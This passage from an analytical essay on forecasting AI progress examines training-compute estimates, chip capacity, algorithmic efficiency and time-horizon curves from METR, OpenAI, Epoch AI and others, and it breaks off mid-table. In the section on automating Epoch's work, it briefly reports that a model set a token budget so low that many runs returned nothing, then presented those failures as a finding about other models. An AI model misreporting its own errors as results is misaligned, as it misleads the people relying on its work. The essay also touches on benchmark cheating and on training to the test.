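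Compute counts also depend on how they treat **number precision**. Epoch AI gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit one, but chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so a developer that switches to it can raise its count with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the gain from lower precision at eightfold over ten years, or about 1.23-fold a year, while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Without that gain, growth would have been about 3.2-fold a year. Forecasts of costs or chip demand should exclude the gain, but forecasts of ability should include it if low-precision training works about as well as training at higher precision.

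Most compute curves also count only the run that produced the final model, leaving out failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and reports that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million hours on an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 40% utilization. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but research compute could still grow a lot while final runs stay the same size.

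### Which models enter the list

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold growth over three years.

Epoch AI's data page estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. An earlier version of the page gave about fourfold, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold. The fivefold figure covers the five largest language models since 2020, while the 4.1-fold figure covers the most notable models of all kinds since 2010, so the step from four to five isn't evidence of acceleration.

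The fivefold rate may also be a poor guide to 2026, because the data behind it seem to end around September 2025. Epoch AI's dashboard puts total growth among the top five since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, so a trend that began in January 2020 would reach it around September 2025. Both figures are rounded, so the date is approximate. The largest run Epoch AI knows of trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

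Each selection rule affects the slope differently. Epoch AI can count a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as improving on the best result on a recognised benchmark, collecting over 1,000 citations or having a million monthly users. Citations take years to build up, so a small model from 2026 hasn't had the time to qualify that one from 2020 has had. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet the criteria or have public documentation. If the list is missing more small models from recent years than from earlier ones, the curve is too steep.

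A top-five rule avoids this problem, but its results depend on how many models developers train. Suppose compute varies between models with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and this distribution stays the same. The third-largest of 500 models will then typically have almost nine times as much compute as the third-largest of 50. If the number of models rises from 50 to 500 a year over five years, the top-five curve grows about 1.5-fold a year although the typical developer isn't scaling up. The curve correctly tracks growth in the largest runs but doesn't show how fast any one company scales.

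Estimation errors can also distort a top-five curve, by the mechanism behind Eddington bias. If 20 models all took the same compute and the estimates are of Epoch AI's "confident" grade, the five highest estimates will average about 2.2 times the true value. With "likely" estimates, they will average 5.5 times the true value. If secrecy lowers estimates from "confident" to "likely" over four years, the curve rises by an extra 25% a year. Real models differ in size, which makes the effect smaller, but it always pushes the curve upwards as the estimates get worse.

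Secrecy can also flatten the curve if Epoch AI has to leave a model out. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the large AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year for three years, but by the end the largest runs listed have only a third of the true leaders' compute, the measured growth is 3.5-fold a year. Weighting by 1/completeness, as astronomers do, would correct the number of models but not the compute of the largest.

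A forecaster can test for both effects because the database records how Epoch AI arrived at each compute figure. In the proposed test, the forecaster first finds, for each release year, the share of top models whose compute was reported by the developer or can be derived from reported details. The forecaster then refits the trend twice, with the remaining models at the low and high ends of their plausible ranges. If the slope barely changes, a falling share does not distort the trend much. The test is best run on a dated copy of the database, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a new definition of the confidence grades in 2024 and a clarified rule for frontier models in 2025.

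### A check from inside Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates against a developer's own statement. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow counting rule doesn't explain why it is so low.

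Vladimir Nesov explained in a comment on backslashN's post where his outside estimate of Anthropic's compute may have gone wrong. He had assumed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens per parameter. The formula for operations then gives 3.0 × 10²⁶. His new guesses of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter give 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. His hardware estimate only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000, because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which these chips process half as fast as 8-bit ones.

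A constant overestimate would leave the slope unchanged, but developers used to publish more about their models, so large errors are more likely at the recent end. If models are evenly spread over T years and the most recent fraction f of them is overestimated by a factor k, an ordinary least-squares fit gives

measured yearly growth = true yearly growth × k^(6f(1 − f)/T)

The table shows the true growth behind a measured rate of fivefold a year if the estimates for the last two years are too high:

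| Overestimate in last two years | True growth, six-year trend | True growth, three-year trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0-fold a year (doubling in 5.2 months) | 5.0-fold a year (5.2 months) |
| 2 times | 4.3-fold (5.7 months) | 3.7-fold (6.4 months) |
| 3 times | 3.9-fold (6.1 months) | 3.1-fold (7.4 months) |
| 4 times | 3.7-fold (6.4 months) | 2.7-fold (8.4 months) |

Kaplan's statement alone doesn't justify such a large correction to Epoch AI's trend, because it covers only one company. If one in five recent models on the list is a Claude model with a threefold overestimate, annual growth over the six years falls only from 5.0-fold to 4.8-fold. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the estimates for other companies may be more accurate.

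"Most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models, which are the ones a top-five curve uses. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10²⁶, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Fable 5. A forecaster can use 10²⁶ as an upper limit for the smaller models, but not for every Claude model of 2026.

The statement matters for regulation too, because 10²⁶ operations is a common legal threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks the threshold could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has since June recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. A compute curve that is too high would make a forecaster overestimate how many models come under such rules.

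### Chips sold and chips in use

Forecasters also use chip sales to judge how far training compute can grow. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI published two growth rates for AI chips that look contradictory. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

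Sales per quarter are a flow, while total capacity is a stock that adds up all the chips sold so far. The two results also use different units. Li's comparison figure makes it possible to separate these differences, because it measures the stock in the same unit as the sales:

| What grew | Unit | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter (flow) | 8-bit operations per second | 2.5-fold |
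| All chips sold so far (stock) | 8-bit operations per second | 2.6-fold |
| All chips sold so far (stock) | Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold |

Switching from flow to stock multiplies growth by only 1.04, while changing the unit multiplies it by 1.77. On a logarithmic scale, the change of unit accounts for 94% of the gap.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed for 8-bit operations. Memory and the connections between chips also limit how fast a model can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in a new index, and recent chips improve more on this index than in peak speed. Capacity measured in tokens grows at yet another rate, more than tripling each year according to Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming*. The chips of late 2025 could have produced anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second,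 depending on the length of the requests.

The computing power sold each quarter (the flow) and the total sold to date (the stock) can grow at different rates. In Epoch AI's chip data from January 2026, Nvidia and Google chips sold in the third quarter of 2023 had the computing power of 394,000 H100s. A year later, quarterly sales were 1,015,000, or 2.6 times as much. Over the same year, the total sold since the start of 2022 rose from 1.04 million to 4.10 million, or 3.95 times as much, though including chips from before 2022 would lower this ratio somewhat. The stock grew faster because sales had surged in 2023, which made each new quarter large compared with everything sold before. If sales then grow at a steady exponential rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales, and by 2026 the two rates were nearly equal.

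The same data have no entries for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, although all three already made AI chips. Adding up every entry gives growth of 3.5 times between those two quarters instead of 2.6. The true figure is probably in between, because AMD's sales of its new chips did grow sharply in 2024. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by comparing the same companies in both periods.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's earlier headline figure, growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The headline described this as total capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the trend came from quarterly sales. The newer figure of 2.5-fold a year starts in 2024, so it leaves out the 2023 surge, when sales grew roughly sixfold. The drop from 3.3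 to 2.5 therefore doesn't mean that growth slowed in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Chip growth also limits how long the training trend can continue. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of the stock almost doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's chips, the largest run seven years later would need all of them, unless runs also took longer. A forecaster who used the 4.6-fold figure here would find almost no limit, but that figure measures how well chips run agents rather than how fast they train models.

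### How errors in compute affect algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of ability. Outsiders usually estimate its growth as what remains after they account for compute:

growth in efficiency = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in training compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same capability. Overestimating training compute therefore means underestimating efficiency, and vice versa.

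Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that makes effective compute grow 30-fold a year. If training compute really grew only 3.9-fold, as in the threefold row of the table above, efficiency must have grown 7.7-fold to produce the same progress. On a logarithmic scale, the share of progress due to algorithms then rises from 53% to 60%. This rough calculation is consistent with Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability.

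A comparison between two models is more sensitive to errors in estimated compute. Suppose a 2024 model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders estimate that a 2026 model of equal ability took 10²⁵. Efficiency seems to have improved tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year. If the newer model actually took a quarter of the estimate, efficiency improved 40-fold, or 6.3-fold a year.

Leaving compute out has the opposite effect. In the distillation example, ignoring the teacher's compute makes the student look 4.3 times as efficient as it is. Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are even worse for measuring efficiency, because inferring them means assuming the new model is only as efficient as the reference models. An analyst who uses them will find no improvement, even if there was a large one.

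The split between compute and algorithms hardly affects a forecast while both keep growing at their old rates, because 5-fold growth in compute with 6-fold growth in efficiency gives the same 30-fold growth a year as 3.9-fold with 7.7-fold. But if growth in training compute fell to the 2.6-fold rate of the chip stock, effective compute would grow 16-fold a year with the 6-fold efficiency estimate and 20-fold with the 7.7-fold estimate. After three years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of two.

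Both forecasts assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. That may be wrong, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the measured growth in efficiency would then depend on runs getting larger, and would fade if runs stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

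## Compare the curve with an independent measure

The checks so far improve a single instrument, and any fault they all miss will still distort its trend curve. A forecaster should compare the curve's slope with the slope from a measure that uses different tasks and judges success differently. Astronomers made a similar comparison when they estimated the asteroid catalogue's completeness from both repeat detections and simulated surveys.

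Agreement between two instruments is stronger evidence when their faults are unrelated. Suppose each has a one-in-four chance of badly exaggerating growth. The chance that both do is one in 16 if their faults are unrelated, but it can be as high as one in four if the faults share a cause, at which point the second instrument adds nothing. But the more two sets of tasks differ, the more likely AI is to improve at different rates on them, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that an instrument is faulty.

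Levels and slopes should be compared separately, because two measures can give different estimates of what AI can do today but similar estimates of how fast it is improving.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how OpenAI tracks how often coding agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may favour work that is easy to check. Its graph of success rates also leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

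OpenAI updated the method for a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

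In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes more than halves the success rate for tasks of that length. It is still the right rule for a comparison with METR, whose tasks run without human input.

These four percentages are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. This new calculation uses METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands. In March the odds of success were 0.30 and 0.15, so doubling the task length halved the odds, which gives a β of 1. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a β of 0.66. The estimated 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, which is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or a doubling time of 5.0 months.

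Growth is only somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported with TH2, but the levels are far apart. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's record.

OpenAI's instrument drifts too. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found such a change among individual users of OpenAI's Codex. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for longer requests, but not for requests that are harder in other ways. If October's tasks were enough harder than March's to halve the agents' odds of success, the agents that completed 46% of October's tasks would have completed 63% of tasks like March's.

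The mix of tasks can also become easier. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. The September report shows that monitoring had grown notably since January. If a workload contained only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 30% to 60% of it, the success rate would rise from 41% to 57% even if the models didn't improve. Monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points to produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%, so a change in mix is unlikely to explain all of it.

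OpenAI could measure the drift by saving a sample of old tasks, along with the code as it stood at the time, and giving them to each new agent. These tasks would serve the same purpose as an overlap set of models.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the internal records contradict the best-known forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, starts from models' scores on the Epoch index, converts them to METR time horizons, and compares the results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are much longer:

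| Benchmark-based horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the Epoch index, same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the Epoch index, best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The converted horizon for the best model was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Extending the fit to OpenAI's two bands down to 80% success gives a horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the most useful because they compare like with like. The ratio rises from 33 to 133 because of the switch to a stronger model.

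Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The two bands also suggest slow growth at 80%. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months, while the 50% horizon doubles in 5.0 months. Transformer notes that METR's 50% and 80% horizons, by contrast, improve at similar rates, although the 80% horizons are much shorter.

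One of the objections that Naam records could explain the split. Some tasks may be impossible for any agent, for example because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to a system. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. Dividing every success rate by the share of tasks that are possible gives the horizons on those tasks:

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
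|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9.2 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6.0 months |

The estimate of slow growth at 80% therefore depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that nobody could do, and also on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by having people review a sample of short tasks at which agents failed. Until then, the record supports fairly fast growth at 50% but provides little evidence about growth at 80%.

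A slow summer is also a poor guide to the long-run rate. The four months Naam chose cover only about one doubling on METR's curve, and in that time OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, then put further security restrictions on Astra.

Impossible tasks explain only part of the difference in level. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the ratio would fall from 33 to about 12.

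Another objection is that Naam's conversion would give Astra a shorter horizon if it used software scores alone. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol has 162 points overall and a horizon of about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, so the 4-point gap between it and Astra corresponds to roughly 1.8 doublings. At that rate, the 2-point gap between Astra's overall and software scores would change its horizon by a factor of about two, not 33. This is only a rough estimate, because the two models' horizons may come from different task suites. Direct METR results for the same models would be a better basis for Naam's ratios.

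Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of its competitors. Such a lead can't explain the figure of 33, which compares OpenAI's record with an estimate for the same model, but it would matter more for claims about the whole industry. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released records as detailed as OpenAI's. On Lee's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 3 points in software engineering and trails it by 2 overall, so at least the public models are close.

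The gap may also arise because OpenAI and METR base their estimates of human time on different people. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know the code, a task that METR would list at ten hours might count as one or two. If this difference is as large as the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and maintainers, it alone could reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 2 to 7.

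Together, these effects could account for all of the factor of 33, although there is little evidence for each. Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of task an agent can reliably take over from a researcher at OpenAI. His case that the growth rate is wrong is weaker.

### Work that is hard to score

Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that software can check, which developers can also use for reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring as one of five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, as Transformer points out. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

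METR has begun to test this kind of work. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models also had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

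These results show that performance differs between checkable work and judgment, but they can't yet show how fast either is improving. A score of zero hides progress just as a perfect score does. If METR had judged 20 designs and found none useful, for instance, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. Giving partial credit, or ranking the designs against human ones, would reveal improvement sooner.

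Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They don't conclude that 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

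The November round shows how poorly an index can predict performance on such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. A forecast for this kind of work would depend heavily on which of the two models it was based on.

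Epoch's test has also become harder, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If ten tasks have an average score of 65%, removing one with a score of 100% lowers the average to 61%. Repeated removals would make steady progress look like a plateau, so Epoch should keep the retired tasks in a separate long-running series.

### Time horizons from other tasks

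Horizons from other benchmarks are easier to compare with METR's because they have the same unit. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026, but a similar doubling time of about five months. The similar doubling time is good evidence that the long-run growth is not peculiar to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence for the recent acceleration, because Epoch AI found no acceleration on a later version, WeirdML V2, though it did on every other measure it examined.

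Results from cybersecurity match METR's curve less closely. *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x* summarises a study in which Lyptus Research combined several public benchmarks with 291 new tasks that security professionals had calibrated. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 to 2026, and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. METR's corresponding figures on TH1.1 are 6.4 and 2.9 months. Growth has sped up on both measures, but since 2024 it has been about twice as fast on METR's tasks. The best models in the study, including Opus 4.6, had horizons of a little over three hours, about a quarter of METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

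Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Some sets of tasks can't be summarized by a horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work, so this suggests that success didn't fall with task length. An analyst should check that it does before fitting a horizon.

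### What to conclude

If the two measures agree in both level and slope, a forecaster can extend the curve to estimate when models will reach a given task length, at least for work similar to the tasks in the two measures. If they agree in level but not in slope, the curves are crossing and will move apart.

If the slopes agree but the levels differ, the forecaster should keep the growth rate and shift the curve in time. The shift is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio between the levels. For Naam's ratio of 33, that is about five doublings, or 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 35 months if it is seven. The forecaster can still use the original curve to judge whether progress has sped up, but needs to apply the shift when forecasting a date for automating real work.

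If the two curves disagree, the forecaster should run the earlier checks on both instruments. If the difference remains, the forecaster should treat it as a real difference between kinds of work and use the measure closest to the forecast's subject, because an average of the two curves would describe neither kind. For example, a forecast of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks should start from the cybersecurity horizons and use METR's faster growth as an upper scenario.

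The further ahead a forecast extends, the closer the two slopes must be. The doubling time is 3.6 months for TH2 and 5.0 months for OpenAI's record at 50% success. Forecasts based on these rates differ by a factor of 1.4 after six months and 3.6 after two years. For a six-month forecast, the slopes are close enough to justify keeping METR's slope and shifting the curve. Horizons are 18 times shorter in OpenAI's record, so the shift is about 15 months. For a two-year forecast, it is safer to use both rates and report the range.

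## Fit and extrapolate with the instrument's history included

Two forecasters can get different slopes from the same measurements because each has to choose which models to include in the fit and where the line starts.

### Which models enter the fit

Many capability curves use only record-setting models. METR counts 17 of its 33 models with TH1 horizons as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 horizons. Restricting the curve to record-setters suits forecasts of the best available AI, but which models set records depends partly on luck. A model is more likely to appear on the curve if its horizon is overestimated than if it is underestimated.

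The resulting error grows when measurements get noisier or more models compete, which makes the curve too steep. Suppose three developers always have equally good models, and the standard deviation of the measurement error rises from 0.3 to 0.9 doublings over two years as the suite saturates. On average, the highest of the three results is 0.85 standard deviations too high, so the curve is too high by 0.25 doublings at the start and 0.76 at the end. A true doubling time of 6 months would appear to be 5.3 months.

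Fitting only record-setting models seems to make little difference in METR's data. Its January 2026 comparison of suites lists TH1 horizons for ten models released in 2025. A line through all ten gives a doubling time of 150 days, and a line through the seven that set records within the list gives 147. Omitting just Claude Opus 4.5, the last of the seven, has a larger effect, raising the doubling time to 179 days.

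Gaps in the list are therefore a bigger concern, as they are in lists of training compute. METR can't test every model and gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. Forecasters should mark the release dates of untested models on the graph so that readers don't take a gap in testing as a sign that progress has paused.

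A trend curve depends on whether models are dated by when they were finished or when they were released. METR (2026) had judged by 23 September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but the public summary came out on 9 November. At 3.6 months per doubling, those 47 days equal 0.43 doublings. A constant delay between finishing and releasing a model shifts the curve but doesn't change the doubling time. If the delay grew from one month to four while developers made three years of progress, the doubling time by release date would be 8% too long.

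Adding unreleased models only at the recent end of the curve has the opposite effect, because older unreleased models are missing. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model family of each period. Any of these rules can be reasonable if the forecaster applies it to the whole curve.

### Where the line starts

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR's later TH1 fits gave 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 for models since 2024. The ten models from 2025 give 150 days, so starting the fit later doesn't always produce a shorter doubling time.

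The line that starts in 2024 gives the fastest growth because it includes a rapid rise and little of the slower growth before it. The horizon rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 110 days. Developers introduced the first reasoning models between those dates.

Whether to extend that slope depends on whether its cause will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Forecasters should justify their start date before fitting the line, and show the result for at least one other start date.

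### One fit for several suites

Once the models and dates are settled, a forecaster can fit results from several suites together. The method is ordinary regression, and its use here is a proposal:

log₂ h = a + g × t + m + c + e

Here h is a model's measured horizon, t its release date, a the intercept and g the growth rate in doublings per unit of time. The term m is the model's own distance above or below the trend, c is the suite's offset and e is measurement noise. One suite serves as the reference, with c set to zero. If the suites also stretch the scale differently, the formula becomes

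log₂ h = b × (a + g × t + m) + c + e

with b set to 1 for the reference suite.

The overlap set is needed to estimate b and c. A model measured on two suites has the same release date and the same m, so apart from noise, any difference between its results comes from the suites. Without an overlap set, the fit can't separate a change of suite from a change in progress. Suppose an old suite gives horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours for models released at six-month intervals, and a new suite gives 16 hours for a model released six months later. The pace of progress may have doubled, or the new suite may give horizons twice as long as the old one would. Both explanations fit the data exactly. Re-running the 4-hour model on the new suite would help decide between them.

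Including m also keeps the fit from understating the margin of error. Without m, the fit would treat two measurements of Opus 4.5 as independent evidence about the trend, which they are not.

The joint fit does not reveal which suite is right, so a forecast of a particular horizon should name its suite.

### Results beyond the limit

Some results are censored: the forecaster knows only that they lie above a limit, such as 16 hours on TH1.1. Censored regression uses the probability of landing above the limit instead of an exact value:

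P = 1 − Φ((log₂ L − μ)/σ)

L is the limit, μ is the log₂ horizon that the line predicts for the model's release date, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose L is 16 hours and σ is half a doubling. A result above the limit has a probability of 98% if the line predicts 32 hours, and 2% if it predicts 8 hours. The bound therefore counts against lines that are too low, but it barely distinguishes between lines well above the limit.

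A small invented dataset shows the difference this makes. Six models follow a trend that doubles about every six months, and the suite cannot measure beyond 16 hours:

| Month | Real horizon | Result on the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 12 | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| 18 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 18 | 21 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 24 | 34 hours | At least 16 hours |

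Fitting a line with different treatments of the last two results gives:

| Treatment of the last two results | Doubling time | Line reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real values, if someone knew them | 6.0 months | Month 38 |
| Censored regression (σ = 0.5) | 6.1 months | Month 39 |
| Left out | 7.1 months | Month 45 |
| Plotted at 16 hours | 7.7 months | Month 47 |
| Plotted at inflated estimates of 35 and 90 hours | 4.6 months | Month 31 |

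Leaving the results out is less cautious than it may look, because it removes only strong models. For example, it drops the stronger of the two models released in month 18 but keeps the weaker one. The inflated estimates imitate those a logistic fit can produce when a model's horizon is longer than the longest tasks.

METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at "at least 16 hours", a lower bound that helps distinguish between growth rates. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 to that date gives 8.6 hours with a doubling time of 196 days and 15 hours with 89 days. If σ is half a doubling, a result above 16 hours is 12 times as likely under the faster trend. METR's interval for the model supports that value of σ, because its lower end, 8.5 hours, is 0.9 doublings below 16, or about two standard deviations. But models also scatter around the trend, and if this scatter raised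 σ to one doubling, the ratio would fall to 2.5, so the bound favours faster growth but doesn't prove it.

### Is the exponential built into the method?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling of time horizons follows "almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve. As evidence, the post found the same trend when it estimated each model's horizon from only its overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the model had solved.

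But the fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the method would have produced a flat line from then on.

The exponential trend also doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In a comment on the post, a METR employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter assumed no overall curve. They estimated a model's success rate at each task length on a fine grid, using tasks of similar length, and kept the lengths at which 50% was plausible. This method gave wider intervals but a similar trend.

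The objection is right about where the exponential comes from. The METR employee explained that the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. From one second to 30 hours is 16.7 doublings, so with perfectly even spacing each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a 6-percentage-point rise in score. Lewis noted in another comment that Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. With even spacing, the ratios would be 1.8 and 2.8.

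The spacing of the task lengths doesn't create the growth in time horizons. If the lengths were evenly spaced in hours, the same horizons would produce scores that rose slowly at first and then faster. METR observed the steady rise in scores on its tasks, and smaller gains each year would have shown up as a slowdown. METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

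*How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks in the range of about one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 had their horizons, and that METR had made the tasks' topics public. That is seven tasks per doubling, so solving one more would lengthen a model's horizon by roughly 10%, or a month of progress at the long-run rate. A developer that trained on similar tasks could steepen the curve, even unintentionally.

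### A forecast worked through

Suppose the question is when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The starting point is Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes. Since 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, the horizon has to double log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97 times. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Models and suite | Doubling time | Wait | 167 hours reached | Forecast for early September 2026 |
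|---|---|---|---|---|
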